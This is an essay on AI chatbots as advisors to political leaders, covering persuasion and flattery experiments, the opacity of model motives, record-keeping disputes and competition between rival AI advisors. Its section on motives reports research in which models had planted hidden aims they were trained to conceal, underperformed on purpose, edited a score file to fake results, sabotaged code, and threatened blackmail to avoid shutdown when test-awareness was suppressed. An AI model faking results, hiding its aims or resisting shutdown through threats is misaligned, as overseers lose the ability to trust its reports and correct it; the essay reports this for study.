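These models had all been told to persuade, whereas in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT to advise. Some of the 572 participants acted as human advisors. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT, some with a human advisor, and some had no advice.

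People rated the chatbot as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisors, each by at least 0.9 standard deviations, which is conventionally a large difference. But they didn't donate more after its advice. Average donations were £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily have been due to chance.

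This seems to clash with the last of the 2026 persuasion experiments, which also measured donations. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude increased them by 21.3 pence.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Maier and colleagues |
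|---|---|---|
| The AI's task | Get people to donate | Advise people on a donation |
| Human comparison | Professional canvassers | Other participants |
| Money to divide | A £1 bonus | £97, if they won a lottery |
| Whether people knew it was AI | Nobody told them | The researchers told them |
| Donation after talking to AI, against the control group | 21.3 percentage points higher | 4.7 percentage points lower, possibly by chance |

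The AI's task probably explains most of the difference. Claude was instructed to raise money and did so, whereas ChatGPT seems to have adapted its advice to what people already wanted. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how it would divide the £97 itself, it gave everything to charity in all twenty attempts. But when it advised participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90.

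The other differences may matter too. Giving away some of a £1 bonus is much easier than giving away half of £97. Knowing that the advisor was an AI is less likely to explain the result, because earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The advice experiment was also fairly small. Its results are compatible with ChatGPT having reduced the average donation by as much as £10, so they do not establish that AI advice has no effect.

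A few lines in the deployer's hidden instructions could turn a minister's chatbot from advising her to persuading her. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, raises the possibility that companies funded by advertising will sell control over a model's biases to the highest bidder. Someone could also try to bribe a human official who advises the minister, but the official might refuse or tell her about the offer.

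### The courtier and the chatbot

When advising on the donation, ChatGPT also affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, while the human advisors did so in 47 per cent. ChatGPT never openly challenged anyone, and the human advisors hardly ever did. Participants noticed that the chatbot agreed with them more readily, but the more an advisor seemed to agree, the less manipulative they thought it was.

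An experiment that measures only how much people change their minds will miss much of the harm that flattery does, because an advisor who agrees with the minister leaves her opinion roughly the same. If she was wrong to begin with, she may become more certain and stop looking for objections.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this kind of certainty. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, which exaggerates the difference. The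 criticism is fair, but their own comparison of advice from people and ChatGPT on the same decision also found a large gap.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. If a minister responds similarly, they could come to trust an AI advisor because it flatters them rather than because it is usually right.

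Another of the experiments compared flattery attributed to AI with flattery attributed to a person. All 801 participants read replies written by AI, but the researchers told some that a person had written the reply. The flattery worked about equally well either way. It had a stronger effect on people who thought the advisor was objective, which could be a problem for a minister who consults an AI because she expects it to be impartial.

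A chatbot is therefore no better at flattering than a courtier who uses the same words. But it may be more likely to tell both sides of a dispute that they are right. *When the market asks no price*, a paper about the effects of talking to chatbots, reports that models tested on a benchmark called ELEPHANT affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48 per cent of cases. A courtier who told both the health minister and the finance minister that they were right about the hospital would be found out once the two ministers talked.

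This makes a chatbot's flattery easier to expose. Suppose the right grant for the hospital is £70 million, but the minister mentions that she has £30 million in mind. If the chatbot's answer moves three-quarters of the way from the right sum to hers, it recommends, in millions of pounds,

0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40

and she feels that she was nearly right. Now suppose a member of her staff asks the same question in a separate conversation and suggests £90 million. The chatbot recommends £85 million. Changing the suggestion by £60 million has changed the answer by £45 million, so three-quarters of the answer comes from the person asking. She can then work backwards from either answer to £70 million.

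Real flattery won't follow such a tidy rule, but a large gap between the two answers would still be a sign that the chatbot was repeating her opinion. She could also ask without mentioning a figure. These methods work less well on a courtier, who can read her face and would probably recognise the trick the second time. They also fail if the chatbot remembers her opinions from earlier conversations. And she has to want an honest answer, but leaders don't always consult a chatbot for one, as Lee's use of Gemini against his critics suggests.

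### Whether resistance can be restored

These experiments suggest that an AI that relies on argument differs from a human advisor in degree rather than in kind. Its lead over expert humans disappeared when it had to write at their length and speed, so a leader can restore much of the safeguard by limiting how much it tells her at once. Leaders have set such limits for people too, though for other reasons. In August 1940, Churchill asked his staff for shorter reports because the long ones took too much time to read. A chatbot limited to one page would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, but a minister could have a human advisor that persuasive.

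This could change if a single page from an AI could convince her of almost anything, but nothing in these experiments comes close to that. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most persuasive combination would move people by 15.9 points out of 100, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at first. Flattery also fails the test for a difference in kind, as long as she can hide her opinion or have somebody ask from the other side.

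Limiting an AI's persuasive power would not protect the politician who distrusts his aide. He was relying on the chatbot's record, so it could have misled him even if it could print only "loyal" or "disloyal". By the test, the chatbot has defeated this safeguard. But Sejanus defeated it too, so this is not a difference between AI and human advisors. A letter that did not pass through Sejanus's soldiers saved Tiberius. The politician would need another source that his AI had not shaped, or some way to tell whether the AI had a reason to get the aide removed.

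## Opacity: knowing why an advisor says what it says

If a colleague had denounced the aide in Rushing's story, the politician could have asked what the colleague stood to gain. That question is much harder to ask about an AI. People often describe this difficulty by calling AI systems opaque, but a leader who calls an advisor opaque may mean that she can't follow his reasoning, that she doesn't know his motives, or that she would have nobody to hold accountable if he were wrong.

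These problems can occur separately. The hospital minister may be unable to follow a statistician's forecast of demand, yet have no doubts about his honesty. A developer who wants the hospital's land may argue so clearly that she follows every step, and she knows his motive. If her own official misleads her, she can sack him even if she never learns why he did.

### How well people explain their own choices

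*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an onlooker would. So an official who sincerely says he wants to close a hospital because of its deficit may be wrong about his reasons.

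Language models can make a very similar mistake. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to answer A, and they wrote explanations that defended A without mentioning the pattern. Those models are old now, but the shoppers' explanations were no more accurate.

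In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued that people apply a double standard when they demand to know how an algorithm works inside, partly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge explains her ruling with reasons that refer to aims and beliefs, and other people consider whether those reasons support it without asking how her brain produced them. On this view, a minister who would accept "the deficit is growing and the next hospital has spare beds" as an official's reasons for a recommendation should accept the same reasons from a chatbot.

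I think this is right about reasons the minister can check. A growing deficit and spare beds nearby count in favour of closure whoever mentions them. But advisors also select what goes into a briefing. To guess what is missing, she needs some idea of what produced the recommendation, and the reasons in the briefing may not show this.

### Asking again with one fact changed

With a chatbot, her staff can investigate this directly. Suppose they suspect that it favours closing hospitals in constituencies that the opposition holds. They give it the same briefing 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and then another 100 times with only the constituency's party changed. It recommends closure 70 times in the first set and 40 times in the second. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

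√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.067

and the gap of 0.30 is more than four times as large. The party is almost certainly affecting the advice, even if no explanation ever mentioned it. With only ten runs in each set, the standard error would be 0.21 and the same gap could easily be luck.

A minister's staff can put a question to a chatbot, then rerun it with one detail changed. They couldn't do this with an official, who would remember the first question when he heard the second. Economists have partly solved this problem by testing many people once each. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered American job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented CVs, randomly giving each a name common among either white or black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks. This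 is good evidence of bias among employers as a group, but it doesn't show whether any particular employer was biased. Rerunning a chatbot provides that kind of evidence about a single advisor.

Her staff can also question many copies of the AI separately and keep a full record of the answers. Suppose fifty copies all recommend closure, thirty citing the deficit and twenty citing staff shortages. If the staff then delete the deficit from the briefing and all fifty still recommend closure, the recommendation probably did not depend on the deficit.

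Rerunning a model with altered facts only tests the facts that somebody thinks to change. If a briefing contains twenty yes-or-no facts, changing them one at a time takes twenty comparisons. But the facts can combine in more than a million ways (2²⁰), and the model could respond strangely to just one of them.

### Choosing advisors for their reasons

A leader who likes the reasons she hears may never order such a test. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people choose AI advisors for their reasons or for their conclusions. The participants were 121 ordinary people in the United States and Britain, and the questions were personal, so the results apply to leaders only loosely.

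Each participant completed a questionnaire about values and then read eight dilemmas, along with replies from three chatbots. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation for work. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, one chatbot recommended the party because being there shows care. Another recommended it because it would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending herself.

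Participants most often wanted to consult the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40 per cent of the time), followed by the one that matched both their values and the decision (31 per cent) and the one that matched only the decision (29 per cent). Park and colleagues suggest that people may go to advisors partly to hear an alternative, as Kristersson says he does. This result is more hopeful than those of the experiments on flattery. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the advice to stay at home.

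The preference disappeared when participants chose advisors for new tasks. They then chose the chatbot that matched both values and decision slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. Participants also became warier as the chatbots' role grew. They refused all three in 12 per cent of choices about which one to consult, and in 38 per cent of choices about which one could act for them.

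A minister should worry more about how the researchers built the replies than about the percentages. The researchers paired every decision with every value, so participants were choosing between stated values that had nothing to do with how a chatbot had reached its recommendation. A chatbot that had picked up on the minister's concern for nurses could likewise present any closure as good for nurses. This might lead to it being consulted more often, though such tailoring did not make a model more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

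### What a leader knows about an official

The best reply to Zerilli and colleagues is that a minister doesn't depend on her official's explanations. She knows that he spent ten years in hospital finance, which party he supports and who his friends are. She may remember that he once warned her about a mistake of his own. His psychology is also similar to hers. She has felt ambition and embarrassment, so she can imagine what an official would do to avoid admitting that his last forecast was wrong. This helps her estimate his bias, which Crawford and Sobel assumed a leader knows.

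People overrate their ability to tell when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people distinguished lies from truth 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Someone who knows what an official might want to hide may still be unable to tell that he is hiding it.

An advisor's career can also hide whom he works for. Günter Guillaume, an East German spy, moved to West Germany in 1956, posing as a refugee. He joined the Social Democrats, worked his way up and by 1972 was a personal aide to the chancellor, Willy Brandt. Police arrested him in April 1974, and Brandt resigned the following month.

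Human advisors can also have hidden motives, even planted ones, but Guillaume's life outside the chancellor's office left traces. West German counter-intelligence connected him with old radio messages in which East German intelligence had congratulated an agent on family occasions. A chatbot has no family, party or career to investigate. Its training is the nearest thing it has to a past, and the company that trained it usually keeps the details private.

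### Aims that nobody chose

Training can leave a model with an aim that nobody wanted, because the developer rewards answers and cannot directly reward the aim behind them. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 old hospital decisions, and in 980 of them the best option for patients was also the cheapest. A model that always recommended the cheapest option would get nearly the same ratings as one that recommended the best care. The minister would see the difference only when she asked about a decision like the other 20, where the best option for patients was not the cheapest.

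Something like this happened in a much simpler system. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far right. It had played well in training, where going for the coin and going right earned the same score.

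People can also plant an aim, or a secret loyalty to somebody other than the leader, by choosing what a model trains on. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an aim to find out whether anyone would notice. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score answers during training. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors, and it began to exploit others that were only described in the documents. They also trained it to conceal this.

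Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that those three teams found the hidden objective and the fourth did not.

One team's failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors vary in skill and can't repeat a game once they know the answer. But *AuditBench* also cites a separate game in which access to a model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. A minister's staff normally have only this kind of access. They can ask the chatbot as many questions as they like, but they can't look inside it or read its training data unless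 the company agrees.

Researchers have since tried to make such investigations easier to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uses AI systems as the auditors, because they can start each game without having seen the answer. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a method that trains models to report their own hidden objectives and does not require auditors to see a model's internal activity or original training data. *AuditBench* compares auditing tools on a varied collection of models with hidden behaviours. Researchers can tell whether an audit worked in these tests because they know what they planted. They have no such check for a minister's chatbot, so an audit that finds nothing may have missed something.

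### Reading what a model does not write

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a ministry could read it for signs of a bad motive. But OpenAI has said that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. Written reasoning may also omit whatever produced the answer, so researchers have been looking for ways to read a model's internal activity instead.

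In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published one such method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a slight change in h would alter the model's final state, at the same point in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to obtain a table of numbers, J, for each layer. They can then read any internal state by calculating

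softmax(W × norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words at the top of the list are those that the internal state generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. They need not appear in the answer at all.

Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered 8, and a pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. This is better evidence of how Claude reached its answer than any explanation it could have written, because it shows that the pattern helped produce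 the answer.

The method also exposed some misconduct. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false figures, the pattern for "manipulation" was active. In another model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, the patterns for "fraud" and "secretly" were active even on ordinary requests where its output looked normal.

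An AI advisor may behave better in tests than in real use. Researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented company, where it handled the email of an executive who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never threatened blackmail, but patterns inside the model for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers switched these patterns off, it sometimes threatened blackmail. A ministry that tests a chatbot on old or invented files could get the same misleadingly good behaviour. Officials also behave better when they suspect a test, but nobody can switch off their suspicion to see what they would do without it.

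The method misses a great deal. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single token, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Anthropic says it does not know what determines which concepts enter them. A model can do much of what it does well without them, such as continuing a passage in Spanish. A habit of overstating every hospital grant by £5 million might therefore never show up as a word. Most of these findings come from a company studying its own models, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of them on a model that anyone can download.

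If a leader can only talk to a chatbot, I think the safeguard of readable motives has failed by the test for a difference in kind. More questions won't necessarily uncover a hidden aim, and the chatbot has no career or friends to look into. She needs somebody to inspect the model, which has no real human precedent, since vetting officers can interview an official's neighbours but can't read his thoughts. But if inspection improves enough, and somebody other than the developer can do it, she might eventually know more about a chatbot's motives than Brandt knew about Guillaume's.

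### Dismissal, testimony and prosecution

A leader who misjudges an official's motives can still punish him afterwards, and the official knows it. Richard Nixon, for example, dismissed his White House counsel, John Dean, in April 1973. Dean testified to a Senate committee about the Watergate cover-up in June and pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct justice in October. He was useful to the committee because he could describe his conversations with the president, and Nixon's secret recordings later confirmed much of his account.

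The threat of dismissal does not deter a chatbot, but getting testimony about its advice is a bigger problem. Without the earlier conversation, a model has no record of giving the advice, and if a committee asks why it did, it will generate a new answer that sounds plausible. The company's engineers can testify about how they trained the model, but if the training left a bias that nobody chose, they may truthfully say they knew nothing about it.

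The same ignorance could protect the company in court, because fraud generally requires an intention to deceive, and a company that never noticed the bias had none. The official who passed the advice on is easier to hold responsible. If he sent the minister a chatbot's draft under his own name without checking it, she can sack him for that, and other officials will probably check their own drafts. But if checking could not have revealed the bias, sacking him would be unfair and would teach his colleagues little.

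Many governments already make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof that anyone intended harm or was even careless. They could treat biased advice similarly, although proving that a briefing led to a bad decision would be much harder than proving that a brake failed. An AI advisor therefore weakens accountability but doesn't eliminate it, because a law can still make some person or company pay.

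### Who keeps the president's chats

All of this depends on having a record of the advice. On 28 October 2026, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Donald Trump about his reported conversation with Grok. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, they told him that the law required him and his staff to preserve, as presidential records, everything they typed into chatbots for official business and every answer they received. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November.

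The Democrats also asked whether vendors or other outsiders can see White House prompts, what limits apply to classified information, and whether Trump has used chatbots in front of people outside government, such as Elon Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). Their letter noted that Grok had praised Hitler in July 2025, which it attributed to adjustments by Musk. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reported that a White House official replied that the administration preserves all records required by law.

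The law's requirements are in dispute. Congress passed the Presidential Records Act in 1978, after its struggle with Nixon over his papers and tapes. In April 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Act is unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional*. A federal judge, John Bates, disagreed the following month and ordered most White House offices to obey the Act. But IBTimes UK's *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?* notes that his order does not cover Trump himself, because courts generally can't restrain a president in his official duties. Staff must still keep anything Trump creates and passes on to them.

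The administration appealed, and the judges who heard the case on 16 October questioned the administration's lawyer closely about the limits of a president's authority over his papers (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*). In the meantime, Raskin and Garcia may have little power to enforce their request. When they asked for other records in October 2025, House Democrats were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas, according to CBS News' *2 top House Democrats ask for records on Trump's request*.

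A chat that Trump held himself and never passed to his staff could therefore be missing from official records. If he typed into somebody else's account, the only copy might belong to that person or to xAI. Federal agencies' records could also be incomplete. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the National Archives expects agencies to keep AI prompts and results that they rely on in making decisions, but lets each agency decide when personal convenience becomes official reliance. An official who asks a chatbot for background before writing a briefing could in good faith classify that as either.

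One of the administration's arguments against the Act applies much better to human advisors than to chatbots. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports the administration's claim that keeping every record could discourage advisors from speaking honestly to the president. An aide might well soften his advice if he expected historians to read it. A chatbot has no reputation to protect, so recording its advice wouldn't make it less candid, though a president might hesitate to ask it an embarrassing question.

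Records would also help to establish who made a mistake. Raskin and Garcia cited a reported case in which an American intelligence report based on a chatbot's work misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to their letter, military officials had been preparing to intercept the ship (Tech Times UK, *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?*, 2026). If the analyst's prompt and the chatbot's answer survive, an investigator can see whether the chatbot invented the cargo or the analyst misread the answer, and each mistake would need a different remedy.

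To examine Trump's conversation properly, investigators would need its wording, the version of Grok he used and any hidden instructions it had that day. They could then put his question about Venezuela to the same system a hundred times, change a word or a fact, and find out how much the forecast had depended on how he asked. Nobody could do that with an aide who had been in the room. These tests would still not show how much Grok's answer had affected Trump's decision to capture Maduro, and he may not know either if he is anything like the shoppers with the stockings.

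## Rival advisors: whether AI advisors would expose one another

A leader who cannot work out an advisor's motives can still ask someone who wants to prove the advisor wrong. Suppose an official tells the health minister that closing a hospital would save £20 million a year. She can't check the figure, but the head of the ambulance service doesn't want longer journeys, so he has good reason to look for costs the official left out, and he knows where to look. If he finds £15 million in missing costs, she learns that the closure would save far less than the official claimed, without having to study the accounts herself. The official will also be more careful next time, because he will expect an opponent to read his figures.

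A rival helps her only if he can spot the mistake and has a reason to report it. An ambulance chief who couldn't read hospital accounts would be no use, and neither would one who hoped for the official's support over his own budget. AI advisors could fail in either way, by making the same mistakes as one another or by sharing the same biases.

### Arranging an argument

Rival advisors do not always appear when a leader needs them, so George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that American presidents organise them. Under his system, multiple advocacy, the president makes sure that somebody argues for each serious option and that the weaker departments have enough staff and information to argue well. For the system to work, George argued, no advocate should have far more power, information or debating skill than the others, the president has to take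 part, and there must be time for a real debate.

George also identified nine ways the process had gone wrong in past decisions about American intervention abroad. Sometimes the president depended on a single channel of information. Sometimes his advisors settled their differences in private and brought him a unanimous recommendation, or he was impressed by a consensus and did not ask how they had reached it. A minister who consults three chatbots and finds they all recommend closure could easily make this last mistake.

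George assigned the job of watching for these failures to the president's national security advisor. This custodian should not also recommend policies, defend them in public, protect the president's political power or carry out decisions, because someone who favours one option has a reason to give its opponents less chance to argue against it. If the hospital minister asks a chatbot to summarise what her other advisors think and then tell her what to do, she is making one system both custodian and advisor.

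Destler (1972), a foreign-policy scholar at the Brookings Institution, replied with a comment on the "limits and costs" of the system. It takes up the president's time. Another difficulty is that the president most wants the custodian's opinion, because the custodian hears every argument. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens studied the custodian's job under Jimmy Carter, whose national security advisor, Zbigniew Brzezinski, openly promoted policies of his own. At a meeting in April 1980, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, was on holiday, Carter approved a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Vance objected when he got back, but Carter did not change his mind. The mission failed, eight servicemen died, and Vance resigned.

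George (1972), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, cited the Cuban missile crisis and Indochina in 1954 among the cases where multiple advocacy had helped. In Indochina, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured air strikes to save a besieged French garrison, while the army's chief of staff argued that air power would not be enough and a ground war would be enormously expensive. President Eisenhower stayed out of the war, but it is hard to say how much the argument contributed to his decision, since a president who invites disagreement may be more cautious anyway.

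AI could make George's conditions easier to meet. A small department could use it to produce analysis that once took a large staff, and a chatbot can argue for a neglected option in minutes, with no career to risk. After three decades of further research, George returned to the subject with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which concluded that a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, gives some protection against conformity but is difficult to use well. Kristersson's request for the opposite case turns a chatbot into a devil's advocate. It may produce good objections, but it will not keep pressing them after he ends the chat, whereas Vance kept pressing his when he came back from holiday.

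### Biases on opposite sides

*A model of expertise* (2001), by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a leader who consults two experts in turn. It shows that she always gains by consulting both if they want her to err in opposite directions, but never if they want her to err in the same direction.

The emergency grant for the hospital shows why. The right sum is £70 million, out of a possible £100 million, and the health official wants her to pay £5 million too much. She also consults a finance official who knows the right sum but wants her to pay £5 million too little. She adopts a rule, based on Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, of paying what the health official reports unless the finance official proposes cutting it by at least £10 million. She ignores smaller cuts because he would want one even if the report were true. But he would not want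 to cut a true figure by more than £10 million, because that would leave the grant further from his preferred sum than if he had kept quiet.

Suppose the health official reports £72 million when the true figure is £70 million. The finance official wants £65 million, so he would rather cut the grant to £62 million than leave it at £72 million. The health official has lost £8 million by exaggerating. If he reports the true figure, the finance official gains nothing by cutting the grant to £60 million, because £60 million and £70 million are equally far from £65 million. So the health official does best to tell the truth.

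The rule fails if the right sum is below £10 million, because there is no room for a large enough cut. If she pays £5 million whenever the health official says only that the sum is in that range, her typical error over all possible grants is about £0.9 million, compared with £12.6 million when she hears from the health official alone. Krishna and Morgan proved that one round of advice can never reveal everything, though a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal sometimes can.

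If a chatbot that favours paying £8 million too much replaced the finance official, it would have no reason to object when the health official reported £72 million, because it would prefer £78 million. In this sense, AI advisors lack rivals if their biases fall on the same side, however hard the companies behind them compete for customers. A second chatbot might still catch an honest mistake, which Krishna and Morgan's model leaves out because its experts know the truth.

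A minister can also give two chatbots opposite biases by telling one to argue for closing the hospital and the other to argue against it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a language model defend different answers to a question about a text. The judges could not read the text, but they could see verified quotations from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Organising such a debate costs far less than hiring two officials who disagree. But if both chatbots made the same factual error about the hospital, neither would correct the other.

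### When competition is enough

The minister often has more than two advisors, and they may differ about several things at once. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that a person who consults several biased AI systems does about as well as she would with one that fully shared her aims, if her preferences are close to some weighted average of the systems' preferences. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull.

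In their example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems. Each has the goal of helping patients recover, but is also biased towards the drugs of the company that paid for it. No single system is trustworthy, but if every drug company has one, the commercial biases cancel in the average, leaving the doctor's own aim.

To state the condition exactly, let u(a, y) be the value to the leader, from 0 to 1, of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the value to advisor i. There must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

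|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible set of facts. In any equilibrium, the leader then gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned advisor could have given her.

To prove this, suppose the advisors are serving her badly. Any of them could switch to advising her perfectly, but in equilibrium none of them gains by switching, so the weighted average of their gains can't be positive. That average is almost the same as her own gain, so she would gain little from perfect advice. The argument requires the result to be the same whichever advisor switches. This is true if a perfectly aligned advisor could tell her the best action, or if she tests all the advisors and picks one, as a ministry might before signing a contract.

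Suppose the minister must fund both the hospital and the ambulance service, and the right sums are £60 million and £30 million. She consults three chatbots, each reflecting the interests of the company that made it. The table gives the sums each one favours, in millions of pounds, in two cases.

| Chatbot | First case: hospital, ambulances | Second case: hospital, ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
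| B | 50, 40 | 65, 40 |
| C | 60, 20 | 65, 20 |

If everyone's loss is the square of the distance between the actual plan a and the plan they prefer, aᵢ, then

Σ wᵢ|a − aᵢ|² = |a − ā|² + constant

where ā is the weighted average of the preferred plans. The condition is therefore met exactly when her own plan is such an average. In the first case it is, because equal weights give £60 million and £30 million. None of the chatbots shares her aims, but competition between them can serve her as well as one that did.

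In the second case, every chatbot favours spending at least £65 million on the hospital, so any average of their plans is at least £65 million too. Adding ten more chatbots with the same leaning would not help, but adding one finance official who favoured £50 million and £30 million would, because the average of his plan, B's and C's is exactly hers.

A minister outside the hull loses the guarantee, but she may still do well. Suppose the companies are competing for a contract and the best plan on offer is £65 million for the hospital and £30 million for ambulances. The company behind B could offer £64 million and £32 million, which is closer both to what the minister wants and to what B favours. Disagreement over ambulances can therefore reduce spending on the hospital. If all three agreed about ambulances, no company would gain by going below £65 million for the hospital, and the overspending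 could last.

Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist, using 100 AI advisors they made by rewording one set of instructions. On film ratings, the best weighted combination predicted real viewers' average ratings with an average squared error about 75 per cent lower than the best single advisor's. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the error was about 52 per cent lower. An equal-weight average of all the advisors worked badly, and on films it was worse than the best single advisor.

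These tests are weaker evidence about rival companies than they may seem. The ethical judgements came from one model with reworded instructions, and the "human" it was supposed to match was the same model with the original instructions. Collina and colleagues also used opinion polls, comparing real respondents with nine language models. Again, the best combination usually came closer to a person's answers than any single model, but even halving the error would not remove it. The theorem also assumes that the leader uses every advisor as well as possible and interprets their advice correctly, which would be hard for a busy minister.

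### Whether different models are independent voices

Collina and colleagues consider advisors who want different things but have the same information. If all the advisors are mistaken about how many patients a hospital treats, competition gives none of them a reason to correct the figure, because none knows it is wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one collection of multiple-choice tests, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.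 A minister who buys the three best systems on the market may therefore be choosing systems that are especially poor at correcting one another.

Shared errors also make AI less useful as a checker. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, it overrated the models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A ministry that uses one company's chatbot to check another's drafts could easily think the drafts are better than they are.

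Some wrong answers are tempting to people too, so a comparison with humans is needed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes one for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean identical patterns. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, though that figure comes from earlier research on other questions. If n equally accurate advisors have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

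n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent advisors, and no number of them is worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1, and a large crowd of them approaches 5. Human advisors have a ceiling as well, but a leader has much more to gain before she reaches it.

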